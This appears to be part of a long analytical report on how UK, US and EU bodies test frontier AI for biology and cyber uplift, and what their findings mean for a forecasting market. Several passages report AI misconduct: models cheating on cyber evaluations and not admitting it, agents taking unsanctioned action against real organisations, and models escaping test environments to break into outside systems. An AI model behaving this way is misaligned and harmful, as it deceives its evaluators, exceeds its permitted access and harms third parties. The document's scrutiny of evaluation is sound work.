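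These sources differ in type as well as in their conclusions. The White House page is a political statement, the German judgement reached the public through newspapers, and the WHO group is a scientific panel without access to most intelligence. A question that accepted any "government or international body" could have resolved YES for either explanation. Adding more authorities would have made the agencies' disagreement harder to resolve, because there is no rule for weighing a WHO panel against the FBI.

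### One past event and a test that can be repeated

In 2021 the agencies wrote that they could not be more definitive unless they learned how the virus first passed from an animal to a person, or that a laboratory in Wuhan had handled the virus or a close relative before the outbreak. They thought they would probably need China's cooperation to get this evidence. By October 2023 they were doing little to fill the gaps. Hart quotes an NIC memo from that month that lists "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its list. The Department of Energy told the NIC that it had no authority to collect such intelligence and depended on other agencies for it.

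Under those conditions, a forecaster had little reason to expect decisive evidence before any particular deadline. An agency's next statement was easier to predict from who led the agency, whether Congress or the White House wanted an answer, and whether the agency could still say it was undecided. The January 2025 memo mentioned plans for a new panel of outside experts to study the origin independently. U.S. Right to Know found nothing in the memo to show who would serve on the panel or whether it ever met.

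AI uplift is a better subject for official findings than the origin of COVID-19 in one respect, because researchers can repeat the test. If two institutes disagree about whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work, they can agree on a definition of a novice, a task and a baseline, and recruit more people. A larger trial than Hong and colleagues' could narrow the range of plausible effects. No experiment can recreate the first human infection with COVID-19. A long-running disagreement between AI institutes would therefore be stronger evidence of a problem with their definitions or methods than the disagreement between intelligence agencies is.

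The origin of COVID-19 is a fixed fact, so if one agency attributes it to an animal and another to a laboratory, at least one of them is wrong. But AI models keep changing, so an institute that found no uplift in 2025 and another that found it in 2026 might both be right, and a majority vote between them would make no sense. Before counting authorities, a resolver would have to check that their findings concern the same models, people and tasks.

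The dispute over COVID-19's origin is most comparable to a real attack, which is one of the ways the Manifold market could resolve YES. Investigators would be studying a single past event that nobody could rerun without AI. The FBI might conclude that the attacker had depended on a chatbot while another agency, with the same evidence, remained undecided. The market's rules don't cover such a disagreement.

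## The UK AI Security Institute's findings on biology and cyber

UK AISI can repeat its tests, unlike the agencies investigating COVID-19's origin, and it studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years. Outsiders can therefore check whether it changes its statements when the evidence changes.

The institute opened in November 2023 and belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI. A finding that AI helps people make weapons would therefore come from the department that promotes AI within government.

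When the institute was renamed in February 2025, its remit narrowed but still included biology and cyber. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the institute's priorities, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work "won't change", which seems inconsistent with dropping those topics. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's work.

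The narrower remit makes it slightly more likely that the institute will examine uplift at all, which it must do before its findings can settle a question on the subject. The same press release announced that the government had agreed to work with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI to help the economy grow.

### Biology and chemistry

UK AISI (2024) published its first technical results in May 2024. It had asked several language models more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, and they answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The models were publicly available, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*. But Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the institute identified them only by five colours and did not reveal whether it had the latest versions. Outsiders could not check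 the questions or the models. The test compared models with experts, so it measured knowledge rather than uplift.

Most of the biology and chemistry results in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also compare models with experts. On two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, the experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models exceeded them "by up to 60%" in relative terms, which in biology means a score of about 61% (38 × 1.6). On biology questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44%, and the best models' scores were almost 90% higher than that, at a little over 80%.

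The experts had PhDs or equivalent experience. The institute's example of equivalent experience is at least four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may have done little laboratory work, so "PhD-level" is a looser standard than it sounds.

Two of the findings concern people using AI. In the first, people without a scientific background wrote a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI models as with the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This measures uplift against a stated baseline. But odds are successes divided by failures, so the increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeed without AI. UK AISI doesn't give the success rate for either group. A 4.7-fold increase in odds could mean a rise from 5% to about 20%, or from 50% to about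 82%.

It also leaves out the number of participants, the time they had and the models they used. If the interval is a 95% interval and each protocol counts as an independent result, it implies that the study included at least about 260 protocols. That would be a substantial study, though still one about written instructions.

The other finding, from UK AISI's internal studies, is that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model (a wet lab handles chemicals and biological material). Those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or persistent people may have both asked more questions and got further. The institute published no numbers and mentioned no comparison group, so outsiders can't tell whether these novices would have succeeded without the model.

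The Trends Report's glossary defines a human uplift study as one that compares people who have a language model with a control group that has only the internet. The protocol study fits this definition, but nothing published shows whether the laboratory studies do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* attributes to the institute a narrower definition that concerns harmful real-world tasks and bad actors.

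An outsider can check very little of this. UK AISI names no models or companies in the report and withholds its methods for high-risk tasks. Language models graded the protocols that other models wrote, though staff tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to validate the grades. Hong and colleagues published counts from which anyone can recalculate their main result, but a resolver has to rely on UK AISI for its figure of 4.7.

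UK AISI has published little on novices since. Its list of posts shows two on biology dated 26 October 2026. One finds that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models works as a safeguard, though later retraining may undo it. The other tests whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Both concern who can obtain a tool, and neither summary mentions a trial with people. The institute had promised regular editions of the Trends Report and more results on laboratory work, but up to that date the list shows no second edition and no new laboratory study of novices.

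### The Manifold clause and the biology findings

The Trends Report came out after the Manifold market opened, so its wording is eligible. Its closest match to the clause is the statement that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". This mentions barriers, describes something already happening, and implies that people without specialist training benefit. But "risky research" is broader than creating CBRN threats, and "some" does not specify the size of the change, as was also true in the first International AI Safety Report. The statement also follows a remark about what happens "without robust safeguards", so it is unclear whether the institute is describing models as released to the public.

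The report's conclusion makes the weaker claim that AI "could lower barriers to misuse" in areas such as sensitive research. I think NO is the better answer, and a strict resolver would give it. A generous resolver could answer YES based on the word "eroding", but only by ignoring the conclusion.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would "previously have been out of reach". The institute had published no laboratory comparison of work with and without AI to support this. The press release also states that the findings are not an assessment of real-world AI risks today. If a question's criteria accepted statements "by the UK government", a resolver could cite the claim about laboratory work to resolve it YES or the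 statement about real-world risks to resolve it NO.

### How fast cyber capability is growing

For cyber, UK AISI measures a model's time horizon. It gives models self-contained security exercises, works out how long a human expert would need for each, and finds the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which UK AISI posted in May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the institute's exercises.

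In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The summary of the Trends Report and the press release give that figure without qualification, but the body of the report calls it an "upper bound". UK AISI therefore thought progress might be faster than readers of the summary alone would conclude.

In February 2026 the institute put the doubling time for task length at 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows about 5.9-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the old rate. By May two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. The institute wrote that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

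The institute was open about the revision, giving both earlier estimates near the top of the May post, but it explained the change less fully. It describes the change as an acceleration, but the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared, while the chart in the Trends Report goes back further. Fitting a trend only to the recent, faster period could shorten the estimated doubling time even without new results. The post does not separate this effect from the effect of new models.

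The February estimate was also internal. If a question had asked for UK AISI's published doubling time as of the end of March 2026, the resolver would probably have found eight months, although the institute's staff had already replaced that number.

The May results are near the limit of what the test can measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test could not show how long a task would have to be before the model failed. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates. UK AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (small units of text), which makes models comparable over time but lowers their scores.

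Two checks support the earlier trend. Leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-task results of METR, a non-profit evaluator. A question about the trend before Mythos Preview would therefore have had a fairly stable answer, but the pace afterwards was still uncertain in May.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

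UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In December 2025 it wrote that the best models "still struggle" with realistic challenges of this kind. In April 2026, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview had become the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

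On its own, the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. But the later version also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely. UK AISI explained that it had tested a newer version, so the two results do not conflict. Still, if a question had named only "Claude Mythos Preview", the resolver would have had to choose which result to use.

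The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is on a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

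The technical report lists many limits. The models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections were off, and no security team was watching the network. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. A setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

UK AISI told readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a comment on what the models can do, since a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could all improve performance. It is doubtful as a comment on this test, because the setup mistake and the missing protection could both have made the range easier, and a corrected version might produce a lower score.

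Peter Haigh of the NCSC, whose colleagues had helped review the range, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He described one possibility as "perhaps likely". The NCSC's printed scale includes "likely" but not "perhaps likely", so a resolver using a rule based on that scale would have to decide whether "perhaps likely" counts as "likely".

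Test results can also overstate capability if a model cheats, meaning that it reaches the answer by a route the rules forbid. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat in at least some cyber tests, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Staff read the records of all published capability tests by hand, and to the best of the institute's knowledge no successful cheating remains in its results. Outsiders can't repeat this check without the records. The institute expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

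### Capability and uplift

In these cyber tests, UK AISI gave a model a task and counted how often the model finished it alone. There were no human participants for comparison, so none of the tests measured what a person could do with a model's help. Help Net Security notes that, for Zero Energy, UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help an attacker.

A strong result still provides some evidence of uplift. Someone with no security training would almost never complete a 32-step attack with only the internet for help, so if a model can complete one unaided, anyone who can get it to do so gains a great deal. That is harder outside a test, because UK AISI can turn off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. It acknowledges that its test conditions differ from what the public gets. On the 32-step range, the models also started with access to the network, which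 a real attacker would first have to gain.

Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of getting past the filters and a 50% chance of gaining initial access, and that the model then succeeds 60% of the time, as the later Mythos Preview did. The novice's chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, which is well above a baseline near zero but far below the model's 60% success rate in the test. Real networks also have defenders, who would reduce the novice's chance further.

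A model that scores zero working alone can still give people substantial uplift, so the inference can fail in this direction too. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it might explain a technique or correct a mistake for a person doing the rest of the work.

UK AISI's difficulty labels add to the confusion. It grades cyber tasks as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert, and the best models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time in 2025. Each label describes the skill a human would need to do the task, not the skill of the person the AI helps. An apprentice has less than one year of experience in the Trends Report's list of milestones but one to three years in its glossary, which also includes less-skilled hackers-for-hire and opportunistic criminals in the category. The NCSC classes both of those groups as attackers with "novice cyber skills". If a question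 about "novices" accepted findings from both bodies, those findings would be about different people.

UK AISI's cyber findings support a cyberattack version of the Manifold clause even less than its biology findings support the original. The Trends Report states only that AI "could lower barriers to misuse in areas like cyber offence", and the May 2026 post states that AI "can strengthen attackers as well as defenders". Neither is a claim that barriers for non-experts have fallen, so a strict resolver would answer NO, and I think a generous one should too.

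The institute's most dramatic results are in cyber, but its biology results come closer to the clause's wording because of what it chooses to measure. Its glossary defines uplift studies as comparisons in "scientific settings", which does not clearly cover a study of hackers. A forecaster should therefore give the adapted cyber clause a low s, even if convinced that the models are dangerous, until UK AISI publishes a trial with human attackers or starts drawing conclusions about attackers from tests of models alone.

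A question about whether the institute considers the cyber risk current or prospective could also resolve either way, depending on which paragraph of the May 2026 post the resolver uses. The opening describes a "growing potential" for cyber capabilities to turn into tangible risks, while a passage near the end describes those capabilities as "already producing tangible opportunities and risks".

### Headline claims and the text behind them

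The government accompanied the Trends Report with a press release and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and UK AISI published a post with its five headline results. These shorter texts, and coverage of later findings, sometimes differ from the detailed ones:

| Headline claim | Detailed text |
| --- | --- |
| UK AISI's post on the report: models have "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology" | True of biology; chemistry is "fast catching up" |
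| Press release: finding a way round a model's safety rules took about 40 times as long between model generations | A comparison of two systems; some other recent systems give way to basic attacks |
| Press release: an expert-level cyber task requires "up to 10 years of experience" | It typically requires more than 10 years |
| Factsheet: the report shows what AI systems "can and cannot currently do" | The tests may underestimate what models can do |
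| Introduction to the cheating post: cheating occurs in "all of our capability evaluations" | The analysis covers only cyber evaluations |
| The Jakarta Post: GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours | The median run took 15.4 hours |

These differences err in both directions. The first makes AI look more capable than the evidence shows, while "up to 10 years" makes it look less capable. The factsheet's "cannot" is reassuring, but the institute's tests do not justify it. This mixed pattern suggests careless summarising more than an effort to alarm or reassure the public. A question writer could avoid most of these problems by accepting only the technical report, not posts, press releases or factsheets.

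In 2026 the institute also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This is some evidence that it does not suppress findings that embarrass it, though outsiders cannot know how many remain unpublished.

Critics worry more about the institute's dependence on AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but notes that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The paper also argues that the institute's way of working, which depends on seeing models before release, has been under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute needs developers' cooperation for future tests, so it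 has a reason to avoid offending them with its current results, and this could lower s.

Political pressure at the end of 2026 pushed in the opposite direction. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. His office published the letter on Monday 30 November, the same day he declared that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. The Zero Energy results followed on Tuesday. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, Burnham had seen the findings before he spoke, and an AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace was due that Friday.

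An alarming result suited the government's message that week, and such pressure could raise f. But the long list of limits in the technical report is evidence against distortion, since an institute trying to please a worried Prime Minister would have had little reason to mention its own setup mistake. The order of events also shows that ministers can learn of a finding before the public. If a market resolved on UK AISI's statements, anyone in government who had read the results early could trade against people who had not.

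## Developer consent in government testing

A government institute can test a released model as any customer can, with the developer's safeguards in place. To test a model before release or without safeguards, the institute usually needs the developer's cooperation. This gives developers some influence over s, the chance that an authority announces uplift if it is real.

### From agreement to publication

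The process starts with an agreement. In August 2024 the US institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not specify what the institute may publish, or when.

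The developer then supplies a model, and the depth of access varies. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, inferred from Anthropic's account that UK AISI had received only shallow access to the model of that name before release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The concern was that testers with shallow access would miss abilities that users later discovered. Access has since been deeper in at least some tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as launch candidates. In a 2026 cyber test, UK AISI switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

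In their first joint test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tried out their evaluations on practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed faulty prompts before running the full set. Their time was limited, and they warned that users with more time would probably get more out of the model.

After the test, the institute shares its results with the developer. UK AISI also shares its findings with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Several governments could therefore know that an institute had found uplift while a forecasting question on the subject stayed at NO.

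Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained in February 2024 that UK AISI would publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The restriction on proprietary information can protect developers' commercial interests, but techUK's explanation does not say who decides what counts as proprietary. A developer can also publish the results in its system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI.

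Some tests have produced no public findings. When UK AISI published its first results, it said it had also tested an advanced model before release and would "share more in due course". In a later post, it referred to "several pre-deployment tests" without giving the number.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The US and UK institutes tested two models together, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each ran its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones. The table draws on NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model's score in brackets:

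| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes' findings | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| US biology findings | Similar to earlier models; mostly well below experts | Similar to the best earlier models |
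| UK biology findings | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| US cyber tasks solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK apprentice-level cyber tasks solved | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |

Both developers saw the results before release, but the public saw them two to four weeks after it, so a question with a deadline on release day would have missed them. The developers' own documents were no substitute for the published results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names the joint test, and OpenAI's o1 system card says that both institutes had tested a version of the model but that their evaluations were "not included in this report".

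UK AISI tested both models on biology and both times wrote that it was not publishing its findings "at this time", without giving a reason. A forecaster could not tell whether the developer had objected or the institute thought the details dangerous, and had no grounds for treating the lack of published findings as reassuring. The US biology results were public, but the tests were of models alone, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they did not measure uplift.

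These tests also provide evidence that developer consent does not always keep unfavorable results from being published. Both institutes publicly reported that they could get past the safeguards they tested on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in most cases or routinely. The published o1 tests did not cover safeguards, and the summary gives no reason.

Early access also has a drawback. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their set-up to help it recover from errors, but they made no claims about other versions, so a resolver who applied the results to the model on sale would have been drawing a conclusion that the institutes had not drawn.

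### When did Google share Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Outsiders at least knew that a government had tested o1, but they had to wait months to find out whether one had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to everyone on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a Google manager said on 3 April that the model card was missing because of this label. PauseAI campaigns against the company's conduct, so its account is partisan, but the dates are easy to check. Google told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, and did not answer direct questions about UK AISI's involvement.

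The first model card came out 22 days after the release. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google then confirmed that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it. A spokesperson had earlier called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

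The letter, published by PauseAI (2025), quotes commitments Google made at the AI summit in Seoul. Google promised to test models before deployment with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments were involved. Google has a fair defence on the first promise, which doesn't guarantee any government early access. Its defence on disclosure is much weaker, because it could have answered the question about UK AISI in one sentence in April.

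### The arithmetic of silence

From March to August 2025, a forecaster who saw no UK AISI finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not know whether the institute had tested the model and found nothing alarming, had found something and kept quiet, or had never tested it before release. It was therefore unclear how much the lack of a finding should change an estimate of uplift.

Suppose a forecaster gives uplift a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, there is a 60% chance that a public report says so by some date, and nobody ever publishes a false report. By that date no report has appeared. The chance of real uplift without a report is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the chance of no uplift, which also produces no report, is 0.50. The probability of uplift given silence is therefore

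0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50) ≈ 0.29

Silence has lowered the forecaster's estimate from 50% to 29%, which is a real change but far from enough to rule out a problem. Silence would have lowered the estimate to 9% if the chance of a report had been 90%, and only to 44% if the chance had been 20%.

The absence of a published finding is more informative when a forecaster knows whether a test took place. Suppose the 60% combines a 75% chance that the institute tests the model with an 80% chance that it then finds and publishes any real effect. If the forecaster sees no finding, the estimate falls to 17% if they know a test took place and stays at 50% if they know there was none. Whether a test took place, which Google withheld in April 2025, can therefore matter a good deal to a forecast, even without the results.

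That calculation assumes that developers refuse tests for reasons unrelated to the danger. If they refuse more often when they expect a bad result, a missing test is evidence of danger. Suppose a developer refuses 40% of the time if uplift is real and 10% of the time if it is not. Learning of a refusal should then raise the estimated probability of uplift from 50% to 80%. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a test is missing because the developer refused or because the schedule was full.

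A second institute's silence about uplift adds little evidence if both institutes needed the same developer's permission to test. If each had an independent 60% chance of reporting real uplift, silence from both would lower the estimated probability of uplift from 50% to about 14%. If a single refusal kept both from testing, the second institute's silence would add no information.

### Anthropic's halt in July 2026

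A developer can also withdraw consent for good reasons. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models, though it has since lifted the halt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that during such tests Claude models had recently reached the internet from test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems. Stopping was a sensible precaution, and it would have been reckless to continue with the same set-up just to give evaluators results.

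The motive for a halt doesn't matter to a forecaster, though. In the earlier illustration, a halt that cut the chance of examination from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve s from about 0.52 to about 0.26. A question on cyber uplift with a short deadline would then be much less likely to resolve YES.

The accidents may have a longer-lasting effect on testing conditions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Evaluators need these permissions to find out what a model can do at its best. Tighter conditions would make tests safer but could make them less likely to detect uplift.

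### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The evaluators are private bodies, but some forecasting questions can be resolved using their findings, and the terms they work under are more public than those of the government institutes.

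The bargaining was over publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then moved some way towards the evaluators. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, it announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Reuters describes Anthropic's terms, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out much of OpenAI's:

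| Evaluator and host | Subject | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
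| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run. None of OpenAI's four assessors has uplift as its stated subject. At Anthropic, SecureBio's work is closest to the Manifold question, but SecureBio is also the evaluator that needs permission to publish. Anthropic may relax this requirement after the review, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. For now, a forecaster should give less weight to silence from SecureBio than from METR.

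METR's right to dispute redactions means readers can learn that Anthropic removed something METR considered important, even though they may not learn what it was. Apollo has a similar protection. It can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. After investigating OpenAI's agents in August 2026, METR said in a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026) that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers treat the absence of a finding as evidence about the investigation itself.

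OpenAI gives its assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company also approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is based on published terms.

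Staff may be reluctant to talk even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the two employees' account will be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

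Money is another source of influence. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody doing this work should have other significant business with the developer.

### Testing without consent

Unlike UK AISI, the European Commission can require companies to give it access to their general-purpose models for evaluation. It has had this power under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Commission can use it when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect the whole EU market. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model's source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual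 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power has so far produced no known published findings. It is also limited as a source of answers to forecasting questions, because the article doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its findings. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so the power gives the Commission less access to the unreleased versions that developers voluntarily show to institutes. Its main advantage is that a developer expecting a bad result can't simply decline.

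Other compulsory schemes are further off. Britain had still not announced mandatory testing before release in August 2026, eWeek reported. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These compliance audits need not measure uplift, and developers will still choose their auditors.

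The best argument for consent is that it improves the evidence. A cooperative developer can hand over early versions, remove safeguards and explain odd results. It can also correct mistakes before they become official findings. A developer is well placed to recognise faults like those in the test version of o1, which an institute working alone might have mistaken for a lack of ability. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to risk, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, but that evaluators with deep access can report their reasoned conclusions instead.

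The developer's chance to comment can also delay a finding. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and a fixed period would do little harm to a forecasting question with a distant deadline. With an open-ended period, the developer could delay the finding until after the question's deadline.

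Which system would reveal more uplift depends on how these effects balance. Suppose that, under consent, an institute has a 75% chance of testing a dangerous model, a 90% chance of detecting the uplift and an 80% chance of publishing it. Then s is 0.54. Under compulsion, the chance of a test might rise to 95%, while weaker cooperation lowers the chance of detection to 65%. With a 90% chance of publication, s is then 0.56, which is hardly different. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the power to demand a model is not enough on its own. Raising the chance of publication under consent from 80% to 95% would increase s to 0.64 without reducing the developer's control over access.

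## US government evaluations of Chinese and American models

China's leading AI developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run the models. A government institute can therefore test these open-weight models without the developer's consent. But it may be more willing to criticise a rival country's models than its own country's. CAISI has published more on Chinese models than on any others, and its instructions include promoting American AI.

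### What CAISI is for

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute its present name. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

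The Commerce Department told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This mandate covers most of the topics of uplift questions. But findings based on classified work could stay secret, and CAISI could cite the word "demonstrable" as a reason not to report a danger it only suspects.

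The rest of CAISI's mandate is more openly about national interests. CAISI is to compare American AI with "adversary" AI, look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, resist foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". It is also the industry's main contact in the government. An official finding that an American model helps novices make weapons would serve the first part of the mandate but could embarrass the companies that CAISI is supposed to help.

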